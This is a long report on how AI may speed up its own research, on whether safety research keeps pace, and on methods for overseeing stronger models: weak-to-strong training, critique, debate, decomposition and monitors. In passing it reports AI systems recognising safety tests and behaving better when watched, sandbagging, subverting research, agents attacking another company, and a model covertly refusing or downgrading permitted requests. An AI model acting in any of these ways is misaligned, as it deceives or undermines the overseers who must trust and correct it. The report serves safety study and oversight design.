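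Davidson and Houlden, whose work the research organisation Forethought published, guess that after full automation the loop would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into one, but think it somewhat unlikely that it would compress more than ten. A company moving at 1.7 times its old pace makes about 20 months of progress in a year, with people still doing much of the work. Reaching three years of progress in a year would take less than another doubling of the present pace, and reaching ten would take almost six times the present pace.

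### Why the loop may stay slow

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that these trends lead to an explosion, although they expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that most tests of progress towards self-improving AI use tasks whose success is easy to verify. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own first tests, they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

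This fits most of the other evidence. Epoch found the same gap in its own work and warns that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. At OpenAI, agents do little high-level planning. A plausible explanation is that choosing good research questions is hard to supervise, so developers can't easily train models to do it.

When compute is scarce, faster progress depends on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. Models have done worst at this. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month, and a tenth of them produce something useful. Once the chips are fully used, agents that write code ten times faster still produce only ten useful results a month. If the agents chose experiments well enough that a fifth succeeded, the company would get twenty.

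Agents also compete with the experiments for chips. If the median OpenAI researcher's use kept doubling every month from $2,400 a day, it would reach almost $10 million a day within a year. Even if computation became much cheaper, the company couldn't sustain that growth for long. Most of the growth so far has probably come from people learning to use a tool they had barely used in January, and that kind of growth will stop once everyone uses it.

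Neither limit is fixed. Better algorithms can make experiments cheaper, and the rise in Epoch's best score suggests that models can quickly get better at loosely defined work. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models. If agents start producing papers that experts accept, the best evidence for a slow loop will no longer hold.

In their other main argument, Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations outside the AI companies to change more slowly than AI does, and so to limit how quickly it affects society. In their example, AI might find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. This is a strong argument that AI will be slow to cure diseases or transform most jobs, but a much weaker argument that the feedback loop will be slow, because an AI company can use a new training method without running a clinical trial or persuading anyone outside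 the company. Slow adoption elsewhere would also do little to protect people from a dangerous system inside the company that built it.

The evidence best supports the view that the feedback loop has started but still depends heavily on people. AI agents already speed up research at the leading companies, probably noticeably, but nobody has shown that they can direct it. If they can't learn to direct research, the speed-up will level off as the easily checked tasks run out. If they can, the AI Futures Project's dates could be about right, and there may be little warning, because judgement is much harder to measure than coding success.

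### How to tell whether oversight is falling behind

Better data would settle some of this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics covering how much of AI research companies have automated, how fast AI is progressing and how well people can still oversee the work.

The simplest measures track how much companies rely on AI: how many researchers they employ, how they divide their compute, and how much of their research budget goes on capital, such as computing, instead of people. As a rough example of the last measure, if a researcher costs $4,000 per working day, which is an invented figure, then OpenAI's figures of $600 and $2,400 for AI use are 13% and 38% of the combined cost. A rise like that within a few months would show that the company was shifting work to AI, but not whether the work was any good. Companies could also survey staff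 about how much AI helps them, or run randomised trials that compare people with AI. The trials give better evidence but take much more effort.

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a team's agents produce work that needs ten hours of review a week, and the team does all ten. A year later the agents produce four times as much, the team spends 15 hours on review, and AI tools do the equivalent of ten more. Oversight has grown by 150%, but there is now a gap of 15 hours a week. Measuring only how much review people do would make this look like an improvement.

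Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and people can monitor them continuously in ways that human employees would never accept. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend that time on review, though they could just as easily spend it on more capability research.

Five of the metrics bear most directly on this. The paper ranks them by how hard they would be for a company to collect, and each could give a different kind of warning:

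| Metric | Effort | Possible sign that oversight is falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low | AI makes more of the important decisions, with no increase in checking |
| How researchers spend their time | Low | Time spent on review grows more slowly than the agents' output |
| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Low | Agents can change more important systems without approval |
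| Incidents in which AI subverts the research | Medium | Incidents become more common or more serious |
| Looking back at how well oversight worked | High | Later checks find more errors that reviewers missed |

No single metric is enough. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its work. A fall in recorded subversion could mean that AI systems are behaving better or that people are catching less of it. Only the retrospective checks can show which is true, and they take the most work.

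A company could do such a check by giving a second team, with much more time, 1,000 AI-written changes from January and 1,000 from October that its reviewers had approved. Suppose the second team finds serious errors in 10 of the January changes and 40 of the October ones, and the agents produced four times as many approved changes in October. The number of serious errors getting past reviewers would then have risen sixteenfold, even though 96% of the changes approved in October had no serious errors.

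OpenAI's November report covers agent use, its cost relative to human labour, how researchers spend their time, code, experiments and model capability. Only the data on researchers' time bears directly on oversight, and it can't show what reviewers miss. Companies may not want to publish more revealing figures, since rivals could learn from them and a high error rate would look bad. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps releasing only industry-wide totals. These would show the public how fast automation was spreading but could hide one company with much worse oversight than the rest, so a regulator or outside auditor would still need to see each company's numbers.

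## Whether AI speeds up capability research before safety research

OpenAI's and METR's figures cover AI research as a whole, so a 1.7-fold speed-up could mean that agents help every team equally, or that they help capability teams a lot and safety teams hardly at all.

The researcher Jan Wehner uses two imagined worlds to illustrate why the order matters. In the first, AI makes capability research ten times as fast in 2030, but alignment research gets no comparable boost until 2032 because it depends on insights that are hard to test. In the second, AI helps solve key alignment problems in 2030, while capability research doesn't speed up until 2032 because it mostly needs ever more compute. By then, people already know how to make the new systems safe.

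The length of the lag matters as much as the order. In the first world, the lag is two years, during which capability research makes 20 years of progress at today's pace and safety research makes two. Safety research then moves just as fast, but the 18-year gap remains. With a three-month lag, the gap would be a little over two years.

The order of advances also matters within a single area of risk. Chan and colleagues give the example of models becoming highly capable in biology before developers have good enough safeguards against misuse.

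### Wehner's forecast

Wehner tried to predict the order in which five areas of safety research and five areas of capability research would become ten times as fast as today, without predicting dates. He rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for areas that AI should speed up more easily.

For his own ratings he skimmed papers and read AI-written reports about the daily work in each area. He also asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for ratings. His own judgement makes up five eighths of the final score and the chatbots' average three eighths. He then weighted the factors by how important he thought they were. For AI control, the calculation goes like this:

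| Factor | Weight | Score for AI control | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Routine engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 6.06 | 9.09 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 4.38 | 10.95 |
| Needs labour more than compute ("compute versus labour") | 2.5 | 8.12 | 20.30 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.62 | 2.31 |
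| Total | 8.6 | | 49.70 |

Dividing 49.70 by 8.6 gives 5.78. The same calculation for all ten areas gives the middle column below. The last column shows what happens if compute versus labour counts for twice as much:

| Area | Wehner's weights | Double weight on compute versus labour |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (capability) | 7.35 | 7.18 |
| Training and inference efficiency (capability) | 7.09 | 6.67 |
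| Data generation (capability) | 6.22 | 5.69 |
| Post-training (capability) | 6.21 | 5.80 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations (safety) | 5.93 | 6.31 |
| AI control (safety) | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| Interpretability (safety) | 5.53 | 6.06 |
| Pre-training algorithms (capability) | 5.37 | 4.64 |
| Scalable oversight (safety) | 4.76 | 5.21 |
| Alignment theory (safety) | 4.04 | 5.38 |
| **Safety average** | **5.21** | **5.85** |
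| **Capability average** | **6.45** | **6.00** |

Agent scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, and post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards.

With Wehner's weights, four of the five capability areas rank above every safety area. Doubling one weight from 2.5 to 5 shrinks capability research's average lead from 1.24 points to about 0.15, and moves evaluations, control and interpretability above post-training and data generation. Safety research would come out ahead on average only if that weight rose to about 5.4.

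The result is so sensitive because the two heaviest factors have opposite effects. Clearer feedback adds 1.18 points to capability research's lead, while capability research's greater need for compute subtracts 1.05. Nobody has measured how much either factor should count. OpenAI expects compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink, which would justify giving it more weight over time.

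### What the scores leave out

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and warns that he is unsure of the weights and the ratings. He also leaves out how easily people can divide the work, where human decisions hold it back, and what happens when AI automates only part of a job. Some problems may get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. A big enough advance in AI might also speed up every area at nearly the same time, in which case the order would hardly matter.

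Another omission is that researchers can change fields. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the OpenAI researcher Aidan McLaughlin said in an interview on MTS that his job and many of his colleagues' jobs were shifting towards aligning the models. If AI takes over the coding in capability research, some of the people it frees could move to alignment too.

A weighted sum also lets a high score on one criterion offset a very low score on another. Alignment theory gets a perfect 10 for needing labour rather than compute, which supplies more than 70% of its total, but only 1.38 for feedback. AI-written theory would be little use if nobody could tell which parts were right, so alignment theory probably belongs even further behind than its score places it. Doubling the weight on compute versus labour makes this error worse and lifts alignment theory above scalable oversight.

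Research that is easy to check isn't necessarily quick to automate either. Training and inference efficiency has the best feedback score, 9.12, but Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents usually failed at inference coding.

Perhaps the biggest limitation is that the scores have no units. A lead of 1.24 points could mean that safety research speeds up a month later than capability research, or five years later. The forecast gives a plausible order but doesn't estimate the lag, and how dangerous that order is depends on the lag.

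### Why capability research may speed up first

Lermen calls the expected difference an "asymmetric speedup". Capability researchers can give an AI system a coding or mathematics problem, check the answer automatically and train on the result. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the best published score was around 20% when it came out in 2024. By early 2026, several models scored above 85%.

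It is much harder to score whether a model is honest, avoids seeking power or accepts correction. A capable model may also recognise a safety test and behave better because of it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs that the model had recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned this in only about 1%. Suppressing the internal signal modestly increased misaligned behaviour. If an automated researcher lowers a model's measured rate of deception, the model may therefore have become more honest or only better at spotting tests.

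Lermen adds that alignment researchers have to answer conceptual questions that capability researchers don't face, such as what it means for a system to be aligned and what it should do when two people it serves give conflicting instructions. Slow alignment research would also delay the trustworthy AI summarisers he thinks people need in order to check automated work.

In their paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues also say that safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. In their later paper, they add that automating AI research would give a company a major competitive advantage, and that AI companies have unmatched data on their own work to train with.

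*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found early evidence that agents can't yet do open-ended research by themselves, but says that automating AI development may not require the skills this takes. If it doesn't, AI could speed up capability research through tasks that are easy to check, while the conceptual part of alignment would still have to wait for AI that can do open-ended work.

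### Why safety research might keep up

The best argument on the other side is that when chips are scarce, extra labour does little for capability research, but safety researchers can often learn something from a small experiment or from reading what a model did. On compute, Wehner gives the safety areas an average score of 8.1 and the capability areas 4.5.

That difference may be overstated. When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research, it said companies like itself are in a unique position to do alignment research that depends on frontier models and significant compute. Its Superalignment team also ran short of chips. Safety research probably needs less compute than capability research, but a shortage of compute may also limit safety research on the largest models.

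Some safety work also benefits from quantity. A commenter on Wehner's forecast pointed out that many mediocre ideas for improving pre-training are of little use, but control researchers can use thousands of mediocre attempts at hiding a back door in code, even ones that would fool only an amateur. Wehner agreed that he should have considered this. Quantity should help control and dangerous-capability evaluations most, though it also helps data generation for capability research.

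Another commenter argued that feedback on capabilities will get slower. Once a model can do most tasks that take a week, the obvious way to test an improved version is to give it harder, longer tasks. A team that had to wait two weeks for each result could try only 26 improvements a year in sequence, while many alignment experiments would still take minutes or hours. This is much less of a problem for research on training efficiency, because its goal is to get the same capability with less compute, and pre-training already has a quick measure of progress. But slower feedback could hold back work on agents, which Wehner expects AI to speed up first. He was happy to defer to the commenter on this point.

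Carlsmith's broader reply to the asymmetry argument is that evaluation problems slow capability research too, so companies have a reason to solve them. Companies will also want AI to do biology, physics and other sciences in which people judge experiments much as they do in empirical alignment research. The evaluation methods they develop could then help safety researchers.

Companies can often discover a capability failure by waiting. One of Carlsmith's readers imagines giving an AI $100,000, telling it to make $1 billion, and rewarding it only after a year of checks for fraud. The owner doesn't need to be able to judge any of the AI's decisions. Nobody can safely test alignment this way, because the failure that matters most is an AI taking control, and after that there may be nobody left to withhold the reward. Carlsmith thinks it very possible that capability research is inherently easier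 to automate than alignment research. He also worries that the other sciences could be automated too late in an intelligence explosion to help.

AI is therefore likely to speed up some kinds of safety research sooner than others. Control and dangerous-capability evaluations could speed up at about the same time as much of capability research, especially if compute is scarce. Conceptual alignment research will probably speed up later, and given commercial incentives, there is little reason to expect that gap to close by itself.

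### Letting safety teams use new models first

Wehner suggests that a company could apply each new model to safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. In the earlier example of 10,000 AI copies working at ten times human speed, a month of exclusive use would give safety research about 8,300 researcher-years, compared with 2,500 from a 5% share over the whole half-year. But few safety teams have enough projects ready to occupy 10,000 copies, or enough people to check the results.

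Only the developer can do this, though a government could require it. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in August 2026. When it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, many projects had to stop until engineers moved them there. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), safety and alignment work moved first. But most of the computing power freed from Astra went to other models, so giving safety research a head start on one model doesn't stop capability research on the rest.

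A head start could also speed up capability research later. In a month of heavy use, the safety team would learn how to get good research out of the model, and capability teams could then copy the safety team's tools and instructions. Relying on a new model is also a safety problem, because people have had the least time to check it. A sensible plan would be to spend the first part of the month testing the model itself, then give it safety work whose results people can verify.

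Priority inside a company doesn't help safety researchers elsewhere. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some outside testers were getting days with new models instead of weeks, and often shared a single connection with strict limits on use. One rough projection, built on the AI Futures Project's model, suggests that delays will put outsiders further behind as AI improves. When AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast inside a company, outsiders who get each model three months late might still work at twice the normal speed. When insiders reach 84 times the normal speed, outsiders would be at 9 times.

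In June 2026, Anthropic tried to restrict capability research by outsiders. Fortune (2026) reported that its Claude Fable 5 model passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Anthropic made the switch visible after complaints. Some safety researchers said the model's filters also blocked their work, including experiments on tiny models. Restrictions based on the subject of a request will often block safety research too, because it uses many of the same methods as capability research.

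Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse, that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI development and everybody else should have access. He argued that the frontier then couldn't advance, but a rival could advance it by using the model to build a better one. Giving vetted safety groups early access without the filters would carry less of that risk.

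### Reserving compute for safety

Companies could also commit a fixed share of their compute to automated safety research. This may slow capability research less than the size of that share suggests. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers. In its main example, quadrupling the compute for capability research only doubles the pace.

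Suppose the company moves a tenth of all its compute from capability to safety research. Capability research's share falls from 50% to 40%, which slows it by about 11%. Safety research gets three times as much compute as before and, if it follows the same rule, becomes 1.7 times as fast. In the model, going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses people in every scientific field takes 18 months at full speed and a little over 19 with the new split. These figures are assumptions, but whenever extra compute brings diminishing returns, a small programme gains proportionally more than a large one loses.

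A company could instead take compute for safety research from what it uses to serve customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), in its model of pacing, treats compute used for safety as unavailable for serving customers or advancing the frontier. Taking it from customers wouldn't slow capability research, but the company would immediately lose revenue.

A company's leaders could make the commitment themselves, or a regulator could make it binding. Either way, someone has to define safety research carefully. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and to new monitoring systems. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the model use it covers, so a company that spent half its compute on monitored models would need another tenth to monitor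 them. If monitoring counted toward a 10% safety pledge, the company could meet the pledge without doing any safety research.

Monitoring is worthwhile, but it protects people from today's models and doesn't by itself make the next models easier to align. A company could also count work that mainly improves its products, like RLHF, as safety research. An auditor would therefore need to see how much compute went to safety research in total and which projects used it.

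### Making safety research easier to automate

People outside the AI companies can do more about the quality of feedback. Wehner wants safety researchers to give more of their problems measurable results, for instance by building models with known flaws, standard tests of scalable oversight, and simulated contests between an attacker and a control system. Academics and nonprofits could build all of these if funders paid for them. If better tests raised every safety area's feedback score by two points, the safety average would rise from 5.21 to 5.79, closing almost half the gap.

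Anthropic showed that this can work for well-understood problems. It measured "safety headroom closed", which is how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score a method closes. Raising a score from 60 to 90 out of 100 would close 75% of the gap. Automated researchers improved the scores on ten kinds of alignment failure without making the model less capable, and their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. That method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and the improved model behaved more safely in a separate audit with longer conversations. The audit matters because the model could have scored well on the original tests by learning to pass those particular tests.

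Good safety benchmarks can also help capability research. A test of whether models cheat on coding tasks would help a company build a better coding agent, and a benchmark for automated safety research could be used to train models to do research in general. Simulated attacks on a control system carry less of this risk, since a better monitor does little to make the monitored model more capable.

Experienced researchers could also write detailed project proposals that supply the insight and leave the engineering to later AI systems. Writing them requires no special access to models, so researchers anywhere can start now. Capability teams could borrow some of the ideas, especially those for training models to follow instructions more reliably, so it makes sense to begin with proposals for evaluations and control.

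Wehner also suggests publishing notes, failed experiments and recordings of research discussions, because AI systems have much less material to learn from in safety than in capabilities. This seems less valuable, because raising every safety area's data score by five points would add only 0.12 to the safety average, whereas proposals that raised the score for insight by two points would add 0.35. Detailed records of how good researchers think could also teach a model to do capability research.

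## Whether weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones

Giving safety teams a new model first helps only if someone can check what the model produces. People can't read it all, so developers leave much of the checking to other AI systems, preferably ones they have reason to trust. Often this means an older or smaller model oversees a newer, more capable one.

Weaker AI systems could oversee stronger ones because checking is often easier than doing. A clerk who couldn't prepare a year's accounts can still compare each entry with the bank statement and find the payment that doesn't match. A weaker model is also less able to scheme, because a long deception takes planning and a good understanding of the situation. Weaker models are also cheap to run. If a company's agents take a million actions a week and a person needs a minute to review each one, the company needs about 420 full-time reviewers,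 whereas a small model could read every action.

These advantages have limits. The clerk will miss an inflated invoice that the firm paid, because the entry matches the statement. Finding a carefully hidden fault in a large program can take longer than writing the program. A model too weak to scheme may also be unable to recognise scheming in a stronger one.

Developers can use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one's training or to monitor it at work. In training, the strong model sees thousands of the supervisor's judgements and can sometimes learn the right pattern even though many of them are wrong. But if the supervisor keeps making the same mistake, the strong model may learn it and repeat it everywhere. A monitor's mistake affects only the action it misjudged, though one missed action could cause a disaster.

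### Training a strong model on weak judgements

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a stronger model using only a weaker model's judgements. OpenAI's Superalignment team ran the first large experiments on it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Nobody could yet study people supervising a superhuman AI, so the team used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the AI.

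The researchers first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect supervisor.

The large model can outdo its supervisor because it has already learned much from its earlier training. Suppose the small model labels film reviews as positive or negative but misses sarcasm, which the large model can recognise. The large model might learn from the labels to say whether the reviewer liked the film, since that rule fits most of them, and then label the sarcastic reviews correctly too. It might instead learn to copy the small model, including its errors on sarcastic reviews.

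Burns and colleagues measured the result by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The student is the large model trained on the weak supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60% of a test right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.23. A student that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. The accuracies are invented, but the PGRs come from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which reports 0.23 for the best method people tuned by hand and 0.97 for the best method Anthropic's AI agents found.

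PGR is easy to misread when the gap is small. If the ceiling is 80%, a percentage point that the student gains by luck raises PGR by 0.05 when the supervisor scores 60%, but by 0.5 when the supervisor scores 78%. PGR can also be negative, when the student does worse than its supervisor. The biggest limitation is that researchers need correct answers to find the ceiling, so they can use PGR to compare methods on problems that somebody can already grade, but not to measure how well a method works on problems that nobody can grade.

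Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. The results were much worse for reward modelling, which is discouraging because it is the closest of the three to how companies align their models. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

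Adding a "confidence loss", which gives some weight to the student's own confident predictions, raised the recovery on language tasks to nearly 80%. Suppose the supervisor gives a review a 70% chance of being positive, and the student gives it 10%. The method rounds the student's prediction down to zero and averages it with the supervisor's label. The training target falls from 70% to 35%, so the student learns to classify the review as negative. This helps when the student is right and the supervisor is wrong, but it also reinforces the student's confident mistakes.

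For chess, a chain of intermediate models worked best. The weakest model supervised a slightly stronger one, which supervised the next, and so on up to the strongest. Developers who hope to use each generation of AI to align the next have a similar chain in mind.

### Later refinements

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a weak model's labels only when the strong model needs them. They first train the strong model to predict whether it will get a question right, using other questions with known answers. If the predicted chance is high enough, they train the strong model on its own answer. Otherwise they use the weak model's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

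They tried this on a 14-billion-parameter model with two different supervisors. SciQ contains science questions, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA tests common sense about everyday stories:

| Supervisor | Test | Supervisor's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR, plain training | PGR, confidence loss | PGR, selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 93.4% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
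| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 89.9% | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 89.7% | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 93.4% | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 89.9% | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 89.7% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The selective method performed best every time, but how well it worked varied greatly between tests. The confidence loss worked well on BoolQ with the better supervisor, but with GPT-2 it made the student worse than its teacher. Researchers could see this only because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers could not have known which method to use.

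On BoolQ, a better supervisor helped far more than a better training method. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, switching from plain training to the selective method raised the student's accuracy from 65.9% to 68.6%. Keeping the selective method and replacing GPT-2 with Qwen-1.8B raised it to 83.4%.

A weak model can also guide a strong one without retraining it. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two versions of a small model, one tuned to people's preferences and one untuned. The strong model proposes several ways to continue its answer. A continuation gets a high score if, for example, the tuned model assigns it four times the probability that the untuned one does, because the tuning evidently favours text like it. A search then explores the promising continuations and picks the best complete answer.

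On a summarisation task, this raised the score of Llama3-8B from 1.89 to 2.19. Ding and colleagues call that a 15.9% improvement, but the percentage means little because such reward scores have no natural zero. The method should work best for qualities that a small model can recognise, such as a polite tone. It can't do much about mistakes that only the strong model would notice.

### Would the results carry over to superhuman models?

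Burns and colleagues say their experiments may be easier than the real problem, and one reason they give is that a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. When people train it on their own judgements, it may learn to give the answer a person would approve of instead of the correct one. The strong models in the experiments may have had no comparable knowledge of a small model's mistakes, which would have made those mistakes harder to copy.

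The other reason is that GPT-4 was trained on huge amounts of text by people who could do the test tasks well. The weak labels only had to bring out abilities that the training data already demonstrated. No such text exists for superhuman abilities, so they may be harder to bring out.

Both differences inflate the published results by an unknown amount. The student models also had no incentive to underperform. A model that was deliberately hiding its abilities might respond to weak labels very differently.

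A developer could train a model on work that people can judge and hope that its good performance carries over to work they can't. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the developer can't then measure whether it does. In one of their examples, a developer trains a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will then be able to design a better one. If the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the model may only have learned their flaws. They see two solutions. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict it, which nobody can do yet, or they could get better at judging the difficult work itself.

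### Critique

The simplest way to improve a supervisor's judgement is to have another model point out possible faults. A supervisor who would have missed a bug in a thousand lines of code may be able to confirm it once shown the line.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Nat McAleese trained a model to write critiques of code and found that it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the same code. It also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

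Critique has worked less well in weak-to-strong training. Wen and colleagues trained a strong model to write critiques that would help a weak one judge chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning this and three other established methods, and none of the four got a PGR above 0.23. The weak model had only half a billion parameters, so it may have been unable to tell good critiques from bad ones.

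Critique works only if the supervisor can confirm a fault once the critic points it out, and if the critic reports the faults it knows about. If developers reward the critic for convincing the supervisor, it may learn to raise objections that sound plausible whether or not they are right, and a supervisor who can't check them will start rejecting good work.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them.

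Debate could let a judge check a very long argument. Suppose an answer rests on 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. The opposing debater says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds the judge has a single step to check. This works only if the debater can find the mistake and the judge can recognise it.

Debate also requires a flawed argument to fail at some particular step. A safety argument might have ten independent steps, each 95% likely to be true. No step looks bad enough to attack, but the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. If the steps share a mistaken assumption, even that calculation is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues note that debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whereas judging whether a model is safe requires combining many uncertain and related pieces of evidence.

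Experiments have given debate some support. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%.

Those judges lacked information, but not necessarily ability. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. The mixed results matter more for overseeing a superhuman model, because people may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

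### Splitting the task into parts

If work is too hard to judge as a whole, people or weaker models might still be able to judge its parts. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2023 that this can help with mathematics. They trained one model to check each step of a solution and another to check only whether the final answer was right, then used each to choose among many attempts at each problem. The step-by-step checker picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, and the final-answer checker did so for 72%.

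Mathematics suits this method because each step is either valid or not, and a solution with only valid steps is correct. Research on AI safety is harder to check this way. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next model will scheme. Even though this question is only one part of a larger assessment, experts may disagree about it.

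Splitting the task can still be useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. But small errors add up, particularly when a judge is too strict. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound parts, sound work with 50 parts has only a 36% chance of passing. A developer can tell the judge to be more lenient, but it will then accept more bad parts too.

Overseers who split a task into parts must also combine their judgements of those parts. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, two older proposals in which AI helps people judge increasingly difficult work, both assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part. Clear verdicts are easy to combine, but combining fifty interdependent probabilities is another hard judgement, and nobody has a satisfactory method for it.

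Researchers can compare these methods with tests like those Carlsmith proposes, in which non-experts use AI help on questions that experts can already answer. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest hiding errors in research papers and measuring how many a team of people and AI systems can find. Such tests would show which method works best for known kinds of error, and developers could at least stop using methods that fail.

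### Monitoring rare behaviour

Once a model is in use, the overseer has to detect when it does something wrong. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor's flag can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review.

A monitor that seems very accurate can still raise far more false alarms than real ones if harmful actions are rare. Suppose ten out of a million actions are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of them will flag nine. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 will be real.

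At five minutes each, the alarms would take 834 hours to review, a full week's work for 21 people, compared with the 420 people the company would need to read everything. But a reviewer who looks at 100 alarms a day will go more than two weeks, on average, between real cases, and will probably become less careful. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people under pressure to review large amounts of AI work quickly are more likely to miss mistakes. If tired reviewers dismiss a third of the real cases, people will stop only six of the ten harmful actions.

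The table shows some ways to reduce the load, with invented error rates:

| Monitoring arrangement | Harmful actions flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Alarms for each real case | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, 1% of harmless actions flagged | 9 | 10,000 | 1,112 | 834 hours |
| Better monitor, 0.1% flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 112 | 84 hours |
| Stricter threshold, 0.01% flagged | 6 | 100 | 18 | 9 hours |
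| Second monitor checks the first one's alarms | 8 | 100 | 13 | 9 hours |

Raising the threshold is the cheapest option, but the monitor then misses four harmful actions instead of one. Adding a second monitor works better, and it can be a much more expensive model because it reads only 1% of the actions. The figures are based on the assumption that the second monitor also catches 90% of harmful actions, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and makes mistakes independently of the first. If both monitors tend to flag the same harmless actions, the second will remove few of the false alarms.

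Companies also have to decide whether a flagged action should wait for review. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions to finish a task has an 87% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. If the agent stopped at every alarm until a person replied, most such tasks would stall, and staff would soon ask for a looser monitor. If it carried on, reviewers might find a harmful action only after the damage was done. A sensible compromise would be to hold only the flagged actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or changing permissions.

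The problem is much less severe for common misbehaviour. If 10,000 of the million actions were harmful, the same monitor would flag 9,000 of them and about 9,900 harmless ones, so nearly half the alarms would be real. Monitors are therefore better at showing that a model habitually cheats on tests than at catching a single attempt to do something disastrous.

### How good are real monitors?

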